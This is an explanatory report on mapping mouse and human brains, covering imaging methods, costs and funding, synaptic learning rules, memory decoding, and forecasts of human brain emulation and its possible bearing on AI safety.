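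With 262,144 barcodes for 70 million neurons, about 270 neurons would share each barcode. Much of this sharing is tolerable because software mainly has to distinguish neurons whose branches lie close together. Getting the barcodes into all the cells is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells after injection into the blood, but a complete map needs nearly all of them. The proteins can also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon may seem to have a different barcode from the cell body.

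Expansion microscopy can also work without barcodes. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues published LICONN, a method that swells tissue about 16-fold in each direction so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. The team traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as with electron microscopy, although people still had to proofread the tracing. They also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and reveal gap junctions, which are hard to identify in electron micrographs.

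LICONN's microscope took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, and 75 microscopes would need five years. Standard light microscopes are much cheaper than 91-beam electron microscopes, so 75 of them would not be prohibitively expensive. But each extra round of staining and imaging adds time. Expansion also creates a lot of material to handle, since swelling the tissue 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,100-fold, which would turn a mouse brain into 2 litres of gel.

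Faster light microscopes have lower resolution. ExA-SPIM, which costs $175,000 to $250,000 to build, can image a whole mouse brain in 24 hours per colour after the tissue is expanded threefold. With fourfold expansion, it resolves details about 250 nanometres across and 750 nanometres deep. That is enough to follow a few labelled axons across the brain, but not to separate all the axons in a piece of tissue. Its developers are working on a new lens and greater expansion, which could improve the resolution to 50 to 150 nanometres across.

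X-rays can pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so technicians would need to cut far fewer slices. In 2023 Carles Bosch and colleagues used X-rays to resolve single synapses, at better than 40 nanometres, but only in small frozen samples. They worked at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-ray beams. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged tissue at one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. SYNAPSE aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which shows cells and long fibres but not synapses. No X-ray system has yet combined this speed with synaptic resolution.

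Electron microscopes may also become faster. Researchers at the University of Chicago and two other Chicago universities are adapting a type that uses light to knock electrons out of a sample's surface, so it can image a whole area at once instead of scanning it point by point. They have a three-year, $4.8 million grant from the BRAIN Initiative, according to UChicago News' *UChicago part of cross-Chicago university collaboration to map the brain*.

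### Revised estimates

Schons wrote in 2026 that PATHFINDER, protein barcodes and expansion microscopy could produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. He also estimates in the same essay that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. Payne expects costs to fall at least 100-fold from the Wellcome figures, which would be $80 million to $220 million, and thinks later maps might cost as little as $10 million each. Marblestone and Payne suggest in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the first map could soon cost "nearer to $30 million".

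All these estimates depend on proofreading becoming almost fully automatic, and Payne's organisation also relies on funders who expect this to happen. At $30 million, a mouse map would cost $60,000 per cubic millimetre. A Harvard-led team planned to map 10 cubic millimetres for $33 million, or $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, which is 55 times as much. Some of that money was for developing methods, so the gap overstates the improvement needed.

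For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse estimate by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for later ones. The factor of 1,000 is roughly the ratio of neurons in the two brains. But the costs of slicing, imaging and storage depend on volume, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres is 2,400 times as large as the mouse brain in these estimates. Multiplying the $100 million mouse estimate by 2,400 gives $240 billion. The human project would probably get better prices for equipment and could use newer methods, but it would need such savings just to bring the total down to $100 billion.

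### Who is paying

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched the largest mammalian brain-mapping programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023 and set aside $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

The Harvard-led team, which includes Google and the Allen Institute, won its $33 million from this programme to reconstruct and proofread part of the mouse hippocampus. According to the team's grant record in HigherGov, a database of government awards, the 10 cubic millimetres may produce more than tens of petabytes of data. Changes in the NIH's funding priorities seem to have disrupted the project in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues reported later that year that the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support.

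The Allen Institute leads another BRAIN CONNECTS project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. Its researchers plan to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a loop that connects the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. They will cut the tissue into slices, photograph each slice from several angles and link the neurons to cell types known from gene-expression data. Johns Hopkins APL describes a third project, intended to make electron microscopy cheap enough for every neuroscience laboratory to use connectomics.

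In Britain, Wellcome followed its report with a 2024 award to Jan Löwe, Gregory Jefferis and Anne Bertolotti. According to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, they propose to map the structure of whole vertebrate brains, starting with smaller vertebrates and then the mouse.

Davi Bock of the University of Vermont, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map, was among the scientists who argued for a whole mouse connectome in 2020. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he now wants to build a service that would let researchers without access to this kind of microscopy run smaller projects comparing samples.

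The $150 million for BRAIN CONNECTS is less than 2 percent of the lowest total in Wellcome's estimate, but five times what Marblestone and Payne think a mouse map could soon cost. Because these estimates differ so widely, funders can learn a great deal from the 10-cubic-millimetre projects, which will show how much proofreading large pieces of tissue still need.

### One whole brain or many samples

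The best argument for mapping an entire brain is that many axons run from one end of it to the other. Cutting out a block of tissue severs these axons, so researchers can't tell where an incoming signal began or where an outgoing one ends. Five hundred blocks from different mice would contain as much tissue as one brain, but they would not solve this problem. Abbott, Bock and colleagues therefore wanted a map of all the connections within and between regions. They acknowledged that this would first require staining almost a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and slicing it without losses.

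Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to make such maps both cheaper and more useful by helping to turn them into simulations and predictive models. That would also require other data, such as recordings of neural activity. Researchers can currently record at most about a million neurons in a living mouse, so a map of its whole brain would lack activity data for about 99 percent of the neurons.

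Individual differences limit what one map can show. Most mouse neurons, unlike those of a fly, have no exact counterpart in another member of the species. A map of one mouse brain would still include thousands of examples of each common type, enough to work out general wiring rules. But it could not show how much those rules vary between mice, or whether an unusual circuit came from disease, experience or chance.

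To answer such questions, researchers need groups of animals. Suppose a disease increases the number of synapses in a pathway by 20 percent, and healthy mice differ from one another with a standard deviation of 15 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance, they would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/20)² ≈ 9 mice in each group.

Mapping 18 whole brains would cost at least $144 billion at the 2023 estimates, or $180 million if each cost $10 million. If the pathway fitted into one cubic millimetre, mapping 18 samples would cost about $60 million at the Harvard project's planned rate. This favours Bock's approach for many questions about disease, at least until whole-brain maps become much cheaper.

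Wellcome recommends aiming for one complete mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, together with many smaller volumes from brains in which researchers have also recorded activity or labelled molecules. For emulation, the smaller volumes could show how neurons with a certain shape and chemistry behave, and the complete map would show how they connect across the brain.

Funders also have to decide when to start. If the price of proofreading keeps falling, a project that pays thousands of people to do it now would waste most of its money. Imaging now is easier to justify, because researchers can segment the same pictures again when the software improves. But if they image a brain with electron microscopes today, the pictures will lack most of the molecular labels that expansion microscopy can provide. Some electron-microscope methods also destroy each layer of tissue as they image it, so nobody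 could add the labels later. Wellcome's advice to invest first in the main technologies is therefore sensible, and testing them on 10 cubic millimetres would cost little compared with choosing the wrong one for a whole brain.

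## Learning rules, which a fixed map does not record

Even a complete connectome would show a brain's synapses at only one moment. An emulation built from it might recall what the animal already knew, but it could not learn anything new without rules for changing those synapses. Neuroscientists have proposed many such rules and tested a few in living animals. They disagree about whether a map alone would reveal an animal's memories, and a $100,000 prize for decoding a memory was still unclaimed in December 2025.

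### Four rules for changing a synapse

The simplest version of Hebb's rule multiplies the activity on the two sides of a synapse:

Δw = η · x · y

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength w, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.01 and both neurons have an activity of 1, the synapse gains 0.01 each time they fire together. The rule has no brake, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse further. In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added one:

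Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

With a single input of x = 1 and a receiving neuron whose activity equals w, the synapse stops growing when w reaches 1.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) takes account of which neuron fires first. For two spikes t milliseconds apart,

Δw = +A · e^(−t/τ) if the sending neuron fires first
Δw = −A · e^(−t/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

*Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on automating the design of brain-inspired chips, uses A = 0.01, τ = 20 milliseconds and a starting strength of 0.5. With these values, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the strength by 0.006, and a gap of 100 milliseconds changes it by less than 0.0001. Doubling the starting strength would take more than 80 pairings with a 10-millisecond gap.

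STDP alone can't easily explain how animals learn from results, because, as *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* points out, a reward can arrive seconds after the activity that led to it. Dopamine-gated rules bridge the delay with an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical mark at the synapse. In a version by Izhikevich, each pairing of spikes changes the mark c, which then fades, and the synapse changes only if dopamine arrives in the meantime:

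dc/dt = −c/τc + (changes from spike timing)
dw/dt = c · D

D is the amount of dopamine. Suppose a pairing leaves a mark of 0.006 that fades with a time constant of one second. A brief pulse of dopamine with a total size of 1 would strengthen the synapse by about 0.0036 if it arrived half a second after the pairing, but by only about 0.0008 if it arrived two seconds after. Without dopamine, the synapse would stay the same.

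Behavioural-timescale plasticity works over seconds and can take effect in a single trial. Researchers discovered it in the hippocampus's place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. The trigger is a plateau potential, a large, long-lasting rise in voltage in the cell's dendrites. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (Wu and Maass, 2025) summarises the timing found in mice. Weak synapses strengthen if their input arrives between 3 seconds before the plateau begins and 2 seconds after. Strong synapses weaken if their input arrives 3 to 6 seconds before or 2 to 4 seconds after.

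The animal's speed therefore affects what it learns. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second takes 2 seconds to cover the last 40 centimetres before the plateau's location, so weak synapses active at the start of that stretch strengthen. At 10 centimetres a second the mouse takes 4 seconds, so weak synapses active at the same point hardly change and strong ones weaken.

Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, express the rule as

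dW/dt = k₊ · (Wmax − W) · q₊ − k₋ · W · q₋

W is the synapse's strength, Wmax its upper limit, and k₊ and k₋ are learning rates. The quantities q₊ and q₋ depend on how much two slow signals overlap, one left by the synapse's own input and the other by the plateau. If P and N are the totals of k₊ · q₊ and k₋ · q₋ over one trial, the synapse settles after repeated trials at

W = Wmax · P / (P + N)

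With Wmax = 4, an input close in time to the plateau might have P = 0.6 and N = 0.2, which gives a final strength of 3. An input several seconds away might have P = 0.1 and N = 0.3, which gives 1. A synapse with a strength of 2 would strengthen in the first case and weaken in the second. Unlike Hebb's rule, this rule needs no separate mechanism to stop synapses from strengthening without limit.

### Odour and dopamine in the fly's mushroom body

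The best-understood learning circuit is the fly's mushroom body, which links smells with reward and punishment. Each side of the brain has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of them. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Dopamine neurons divide the Kenyon cells' axons into 15 zones, each with its own output neurons.

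When an odour and dopamine arrive together, the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to that zone's output neurons weaken. In simplified form:

Δw = −η · K · D

K is the activity of the Kenyon cell and D is the dopamine in the zone. An electric shock releases dopamine in zones whose output neurons promote approach. The odour then activates those neurons less, and the fly avoids it.

Suppose an odour activates 100 Kenyon cells, each with a synapse of strength 1 onto the same output neuron, and training weakens these synapses by 80 percent. The neuron's input from that odour falls from 100 to 20. A second odour that activates 100 cells, five of which also respond to the first, still produces an input of 96. The memory is specific to the first odour because few cells respond to both.

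Toshihide Hige, Glenn Turner and colleagues measured the central part of this rule in 2015. They recorded from output neurons in living flies while presenting an odour and activating dopamine neurons with light. Afterwards, the output neurons' responses to that odour, but not to others, were much weaker. The synapses weakened even when the team kept the output neurons from firing, so the rule is not Hebbian.

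Later measurements showed that the rule was more complicated. In 2019 Annie Handler, Vanessa Ruta and colleagues found that the synapses weakened when the odour came just before the dopamine and strengthened when it came just after. Two types of dopamine receptor produce these opposite effects. Yoshinori Aso and Gerald Rubin had already shown that zones differ in how quickly memories form and how long they last. Some of the dopamine neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that counteracts dopamine's effect on memory.

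A connectome alone would reveal much of the circuit's layout. It would show that thousands of Kenyon cells converge on a few output neurons and that dopamine neurons reach them zone by zone. Software that predicts transmitters from images would also identify many of the dopamine neurons. From this, an experienced anatomist might well suspect that the circuit learns.

The map would not show whether dopamine strengthens or weakens the synapses, how the order of events affects that change, or how long it lasts. It would also miss the nitric oxide signal, because the gas passes through membranes and needs no synapse. The whole-brain fly models keep the strength of every synapse fixed, but modellers now know enough about the mushroom body to add a learning rule there.

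### How much strength shows in a synapse's size

An emulation also needs the current strength of each synapse, which learning has altered. The 2021 study by Holler and colleagues is the best evidence that images can reveal it. They recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, measured how strongly one neuron in each pair responded to the other, and then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, describes the relationship between size and strength as linear. If this holds widely, a synapse twice as large is on average about twice as strong, and modellers can estimate relative strengths from images.

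The method is so laborious that the team could examine only a small number of connections, all of one kind. A synapse's average strength is also the product of several quantities:

strength = n · p · q

Here n is the number of sites that can release a packet of neurotransmitter, p is the probability that a site releases one when a spike arrives, and q is the effect of one packet. According to the University of Zurich, the same study found that a synapse has several release sites, whereas neuroscientists had generally assumed that it releases only one packet at a time. Suppose two synapses each have three sites, and one packet raises the receiving cell's voltage by 0.2 millivolts. If p is 0.2 in one synapse and 0.6 in the other, their average effects are 0.12 and 0.36 millivolts.

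An earlier study of rat cortex by Markram's group suggests that such differences matter. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that responses between pairs of neurons varied 20-fold but correlated only weakly with the number of synapses. The group concluded from simulations that the main cause was variation in release probability. This conclusion doesn't contradict the finding about size, because the stain used in the rat study obscured the details of the synapses. But the results suggest that modellers should not set a connection's strength simply by counting its synapses.

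Synapse size may work better than number because release probability also tends to rise with size, according to the review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*. But the review notes that synapses also change size spontaneously, so a large synapse may not be the result of learning.

Researchers don't know how precisely they need to measure a synapse. At a panel discussion recorded in Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), Sven Dorkenwald, who led work on the FlyWire map, said it might be enough to classify each synapse as large or small. He added that studies of the hippocampus suggest much finer distinctions are needed.

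Even perfect measurements of synaptic strength would not identify the learning rule. A synapse might have reached a strength of 0.6 through dozens of spike pairings or a single plateau potential, and the next experience would change it differently depending on which rule it follows.

### Inferring rules from activity and behaviour

Researchers can also infer a learning rule from the changes it causes in a neuron's activity. Milstein and colleagues did this with mice that ran laps on a circular treadmill while an electrode recorded the voltage inside one hippocampal neuron. They injected current to trigger plateau potentials at a chosen location on several laps. In 26 such experiments on 24 neurons that already had a preferred location, that preference usually moved towards where the plateaus occurred.

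The voltage rose near the new location and fell near the old one. Synapses may have weakened either because the neuron was already strongly active at the old location or because the synapses themselves were already strong. The recordings fitted both rules, since strong synapses make a neuron active.

The team changed the neuron's voltage during learning to test whether the direction of a synapse's change depended on the neuron's firing or on the synapse's existing strength. Raising the voltage by about 10 millivolts in eight silent neurons made them fire more, but the plateaus still only strengthened synapses. In five active neurons, the team lowered the voltage enough to stop them firing at the old location, and the synapses active there still weakened. These results support the rule based on existing strength. However, the team calculated the strengths from the voltage inside the cell and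 did not measure individual synapses.

The successful rule has at least two versions. In the formula from Milstein and colleagues, a synapse can have any strength between zero and a maximum, and the outcome is deterministic. Wu and Maass propose a much simpler rule in which a synapse is either on or off. If its input arrives between 6 seconds before a plateau and 4 seconds after, it switches with a probability of one half. With eight on-off contacts between two neurons, this rule produces average changes similar to those of the continuous one. Wu and Maass say it is still unknown which version the hippocampus uses, partly because nobody knows how many release sites its synapses have.

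An experimenter who studied only weak synapses could not tell Hebb's rule from Oja's version of it, however many recordings they made. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, a single input of 1 and a synapse of strength 0.1, Hebb's rule adds 0.001 to the strength and Oja's adds 0.00099, a difference no experiment would detect. At a strength of 0.9, Hebb's rule adds 0.009 and Oja's adds 0.0017.

Newer methods let software search for a learning rule instead of testing a few candidates. In 2024 Yash Mehta, James Fitzgerald, Jan Funke and colleagues described a method that adjusts a flexible formula until a simulated network learns as the real animal does. It recovered known rules, including Oja's, from simulated data. They also applied it to flies choosing between odours that were sometimes rewarded, and the results suggested that the flies actively forget as well as learn.

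In 2025 Yuhan Helena Liu, Victor Geadah and Jonathan Pillow used neural networks to infer how mice adjust their choices while learning a visual task. The inferred rules predicted other mice's learning better than standard reinforcement-learning rules did. Under the inferred rules, adjustments were also larger after a run of rewarded trials. These rules describe changes in an animal's strategy, and many different synaptic changes could produce the same strategy.

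In 2025, Basile Confavreux, Tim Vogels and colleagues ran an automated search for combinations of four learning rules, one for each pairing of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, that would keep a simulated network stable. They found thousands of very different combinations, many of which also let the network form memories. No study has established how often several rules fit real data equally well, but this result suggests that requiring stable activity and successful learning eliminates few candidate rules. The voltage experiment in mice was more informative because the two rules it compared predicted opposite results.

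### What researchers would have to measure

Current methods cover some of the necessary measurements much better than others.

| Measurement | Why an emulation needs it | What current methods can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cell and synapse types | Different connections may follow different rules | Protein labels and light microscopes can identify many types in small samples |
| Activity of both neurons | Most rules depend on it | Calcium imaging covers up to a million mouse neurons, but slowly; voltage imaging covers tens of thousands |
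| Neuromodulators | They can determine whether a synapse changes | Coverage is sparse |
| Timescales | A rule may act over milliseconds or seconds | Precise tests usually stimulate one cell or cell type at a time |
| The same synapses before and after learning | Only this shows the change directly | Live imaging works for small samples; new dyes can mark recent changes |

Molecular measurements are improving fastest. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio told the panel that his group could detect 24 proteins in the same tissue sample while tracing the neurons' shapes. This could help researchers sort synapses into classes whose members probably share a learning rule. But as Zanichelli and colleagues report, most existing connectomes have few molecular labels, and tracking neuromodulators on a large scale is harder than recording neurons.

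Measuring every learning rule separately could take tens of thousands of experiments for one region of cortex. Blue Brain's rat cortex model has 60 types of neuron, which gives 3,600 possible pairings of a sending and a receiving type. If each pairing needed 26 experiments, as in the study by Milstein and colleagues, the total would be 93,600. The real number could be far lower, because many of these types rarely connect and other pairings probably share a rule. Finding out which connections share a rule would therefore save more work than making each experiment faster.

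Comparing the same tissue before and after learning is difficult because mapping a brain with an electron microscope destroys it. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but individual differences could hide the effect of training. Payne suggested giving an animal one dye before training and another afterwards. Each dye labels the proteins present at a synapse at that time, so a single scan of the dead tissue could show which synapses had recently grown. He expects this to let researchers reconstruct an earlier state of a connectome as well as its final one, but nobody has yet done so for a whole brain.

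Researchers also need a way to check whether their methods find the right rule. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a planned contest in which participants reconstruct artificial brains whose workings the organisers know. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, could include hidden learning rules in these brains. A method that failed to find them would be unlikely to work on real tissue, where the data are noisier.

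### Whether preserved tissue contains readable memories

The Memory Decoding Challenge offers $100,000 for the first success at reading a "non-trivial" memory from only a map of a brain's synapses. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) sets out the task. Kenneth Hayworth, who worked on the male fly map, founded Aspirational Neuroscience, the community that runs the challenge. He is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which supports research on preserving people's brains after death.

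The organisers awarded smaller prizes of $25,000 for progress towards the goal in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Earlier winners include the study by Holler and colleagues and a 2018 study of fear memory in mice. Nobody had won the main prize by December 2025, although the Carboncopies Foundation hoped someone would within a few years.

Zeleznikow-Johnston gives two examples that would qualify. A team could work out from a preserved brain either a zebra finch's individual song or the route a rat had learned through a maze. Brain scars or enlarged muscles also reveal something about an animal's past, but they are too simple to count.

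The organisers have not yet agreed on what counts as "non-trivial". Members of the 2025 panel suggested measuring how much information is decoded. Deciding whether an animal had learned to fear a sound gives one bit, and a guess would be right half the time. Picking out a bird's song from 1,000 equally likely songs gives about ten bits, and a guess would be right once in 1,000 times. It is also unclear whether the decoding method must come from the connectome. A team might train software on many birds with known songs, then use it to identify a new bird's song without understanding the circuit.

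The panellists disagreed about how close they were to reading a memory from a connectome. Dorkenwald thought researchers would struggle to read any memory from a mouse brain, even with its entire connectome. He considered birdsong one of the easiest targets, but guessed that the song's sequence is not stored as a simple chain of connected neurons. Michał Januszewski, who develops Google's neuron-tracing software, said a whole brain wasn't necessary. He suggested mapping a small area whose role is already known, such as the part of the amygdala involved in learned fear, and saw the remaining obstacles as mostly organisational.

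Experiments on engrams, the physical traces of particular memories, give some support to the optimists. In the 2018 study, synapses between neurons holding the same memory were stronger than others. Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* describes later work by a Korean team led by Bongkyun Kang. In that work, these synapses became larger and more numerous after learning. When the researchers blocked protein production once, the synapses grew less, but some of the increase in number remained. The animals recalled the memory less well, but the researchers could still trigger it artificially. A map might therefore preserve a memory that the animal could no longer easily recall.

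*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, published in *Science* in August 2026, complicates the idea that large synapses hold memories. In the study, mice learned to fear one chamber and then entered artificial hibernation. More than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared and firing rates fell by about 70 percent, according to WPI-IIIS, a research institute at the University of Tsukuba. The mice still remembered the chamber, and their place cells still represented locations much as before.

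The synapses that survived were often ones where a single swelling on an axon contacts several neighbouring points. Kazumasa Tanaka, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*Memory may not work how we thought*) that the arrangement of the broader network seemed more important than sturdy individual connections. This is encouraging for memory decoding, because an electron microscope can show which synapses share a swelling. But the study found an association between this arrangement and memory, and did not decode what any mouse remembered. Some of the lost synapses may also have regrown before the memory tests.

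In a survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston helped conduct, the typical neuroscientist gave a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and that someone could eventually upload it. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that winning the prize would strengthen the case for brain preservation, while many determined but failed attempts would weaken it. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because it might mean that the tissue had lost the memory, but it could also come from errors in tracing the neurons or missing molecular labels. To separate these explanations, researchers could first try to decode memories that they had stored in artificial brains.

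## Forecasts of human brain emulation and their bearing on AI

The main forecasts put the first emulation of a human brain anywhere from the late 2040s to after 2100. The dates differ mostly because the forecasts are based on different assumptions about how much detail an emulation needs, how much money a project can spend and which part of the work will take longest. Some writers on AI safety follow these forecasts because they hope emulated people could make the arrival of very capable AI less dangerous. Most forecasts put such AI earlier than emulation, so emulation would probably come too late to help unless AI development slowed down.

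### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when computers would be fast enough, not when neuroscientists would know enough. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of parts to simulate by the operations that each part needs per step and by the number of steps per second. At level 5, which includes ion channels and voltages, a human brain needs

10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps a second = 10^22 operations a second.

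They then extended past trends in computing to find the year when $1 million would buy that speed. Performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years in the faster trend, taken from supercomputers, and every 6.4 years in the slower one, taken from ordinary computers. The faster trend gives dates of 2019 for level 4, 2033 for level 5 and 2044 for level 6, while the slower one gives 2042, 2068 and 2087. A budget of $1 billion brings the dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one.

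From this, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. On the slower trend, only the billion-dollar project would succeed by then, in 2049. The dates on the faster trend also look too early for a budget of $1 million, because they seem to start from Roadrunner, the top supercomputer of 2008, which cost about $100 million. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 3.7 years, the same power would take about seven more years to reach $1 million.

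Fast enough computers have not been sufficient to emulate even small brains. The roadmap found by the same method that the computers of 2008 could already run a fairly coarse emulation of a honeybee's brain, which has 950,000 neurons, but eighteen years later nobody has done so.

### Where the 2064 median comes from

The often-quoted median of 2064 is not in the roadmap, which gives no median. It comes from a later model by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He treated the main unknowns as random variables and generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, the program draws

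- a level of detail, usually within about one level of detailed electrophysiology,
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion,
- a trend in computing power that fits past data and eventually levels off,
- a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins, and roughly a decade for that work to succeed, and
- a much less certain time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

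Emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If computers are fast enough in 2050, scanners work in 2042 and neuroscientists can interpret the scans in 2061, the program records 2061 as the arrival date.

Half of the successful futures reach emulation by 2064, and the middle half do so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent succeed before 2040. Computing is the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

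The median excludes the fifth of futures in which computing power levels off too soon for emulation to arrive. If these count as failures, the median date falls somewhere between 2064 and 2080, when 62.5 percent of the successful futures (0.5/0.8) have achieved emulation. The model also assumes that a scan can capture what matters, but the neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey were less sure of this.

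The result depends heavily on the assumed trend in computing. An earlier version, which used older data, had a median of 2059, but computers never became fast enough in 51 percent of its futures. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. When Sandberg instead used a simple exponential trend, which has no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slow long-run average rather than the faster progress after 2000. He describes the model's other inputs as largely his own guesses, so 2064 is a consistent working-out of one researcher's view, not a summary of expert opinion.

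### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade. It puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates that a well-validated model of this size would take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly arriving as late as the 2090s.

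Schons based these dates on conversations with dozens of experts and on technology trends, without a formal model. His cost estimate for a human emulation is lower than the roughly $100 billion he estimates for the first human map alone, so he presumably expects mapping to become cheaper in the meantime. He is forecasting a generic human brain assembled from many people's data. An emulation with one person's memories and personality would be harder and probably come later.

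| Forecast | First human emulation | Method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before 2050, if level 5 is enough | Trends in computing | Computing power and money for scanning |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064, if it ever arrives | 100,000 random futures | Computing power in 56 percent of cases |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Expert interviews and trends | Data on how neurons behave |

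Money helps with some obstacles to brain emulation more than others. A funder can speed up scanning or computing by buying more machines, but, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted, investment does less to close gaps in neuroscientists' understanding. For mammals, the main gap is how to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules, which Schons considers surprisingly underexplored. If such inference fails, a billion-dollar map of a mouse brain would not lead to an emulation.

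Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are mostly earlier than those for brain emulation. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, so any comparison with emulation depends heavily on the definition of AGI.

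### Scoring the roadmap's milestones

The roadmap also listed milestones toward a human emulation. The table includes scores for all of them except the simulation of a complete cell, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not consider strictly necessary.

| Milestone | Status in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases with known answers | Partly met | The worm signal atlas and the zebrafish benchmark allow some checks |
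| Finding the right level of detail | Not met | Researchers still disagree, and few experiments address it |
| Simulated body | Mostly met for worms and flies | Simulated bodies crawl and walk realistically |
| Special-purpose hardware | Met | SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and Hala Point work, though emulation may not need them |
| Simulated organism, from general data on the species | Partly met | Simulated worms crawl, but with crude senses |
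| Deducing function from scans | Not met | Synapse size predicts strength in one area of mouse cortex |
| Complete inventory of a nervous system | Not met | Researchers have the worm's wiring but not its cells' full electrical properties |
| Automated path from tissue to model | Not met | People still proofread the maps |
| Emulation of part of a nervous system | Partly met | A fly model predicts many feeding and grooming responses |
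| Emulation of an animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as the worm | Not met | Models predict the worm's signals poorly |
| Emulation of an invertebrate that learns | Not met | Whole-brain fly models keep their synapses fixed |
| Emulation of a small mammal, a large mammal and a human | None met | No mammal has a complete connectome |

Sandberg and Bostrom did not date most of these milestones. They expected emulations of simple mammals roughly in the 2030s, one to two decades before human ones, and that forecast has not yet failed. They were too optimistic about invertebrates, because in 2008 they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate one.

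They were right about where progress would be slow. They predicted that computers and simulated bodies would improve without help, because the games industry, medicine and other markets would pay for them. They thought measuring function from images and scanning large volumes of tissue would depend on a few researchers and be hardest to forecast. The milestones met so far are mainly in the areas with outside customers.

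### Emulated people as a safer kind of AI

Many AI safety researchers fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before they know how to give those systems acceptable goals. An emulated person would already have human values and could, in principle, be copied or run faster than a biological brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment with human values among the reasons for pursuing emulation. In the dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work*, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss an uploading plan that the organiser considered "huge if true".

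*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation could make itself more intelligent and perhaps prevent an AI catastrophe, but argues that researchers would have to produce many partial emulations first. A partial emulation might be an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or a working copy of some learning mechanism in the cortex. AI developers could use either without waiting for the rest of the brain. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would make AI more capable without providing an emulated person to help control it.

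The author considers secrecy an unreliable solution because such a large project would probably leak. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data could also defeat the purpose of emulating a human brain, because it is easier to train a substitute that works than one that works as a human brain does. The result could behave like a person for 30 seconds, then become less like one as its artificial learning rules took effect.

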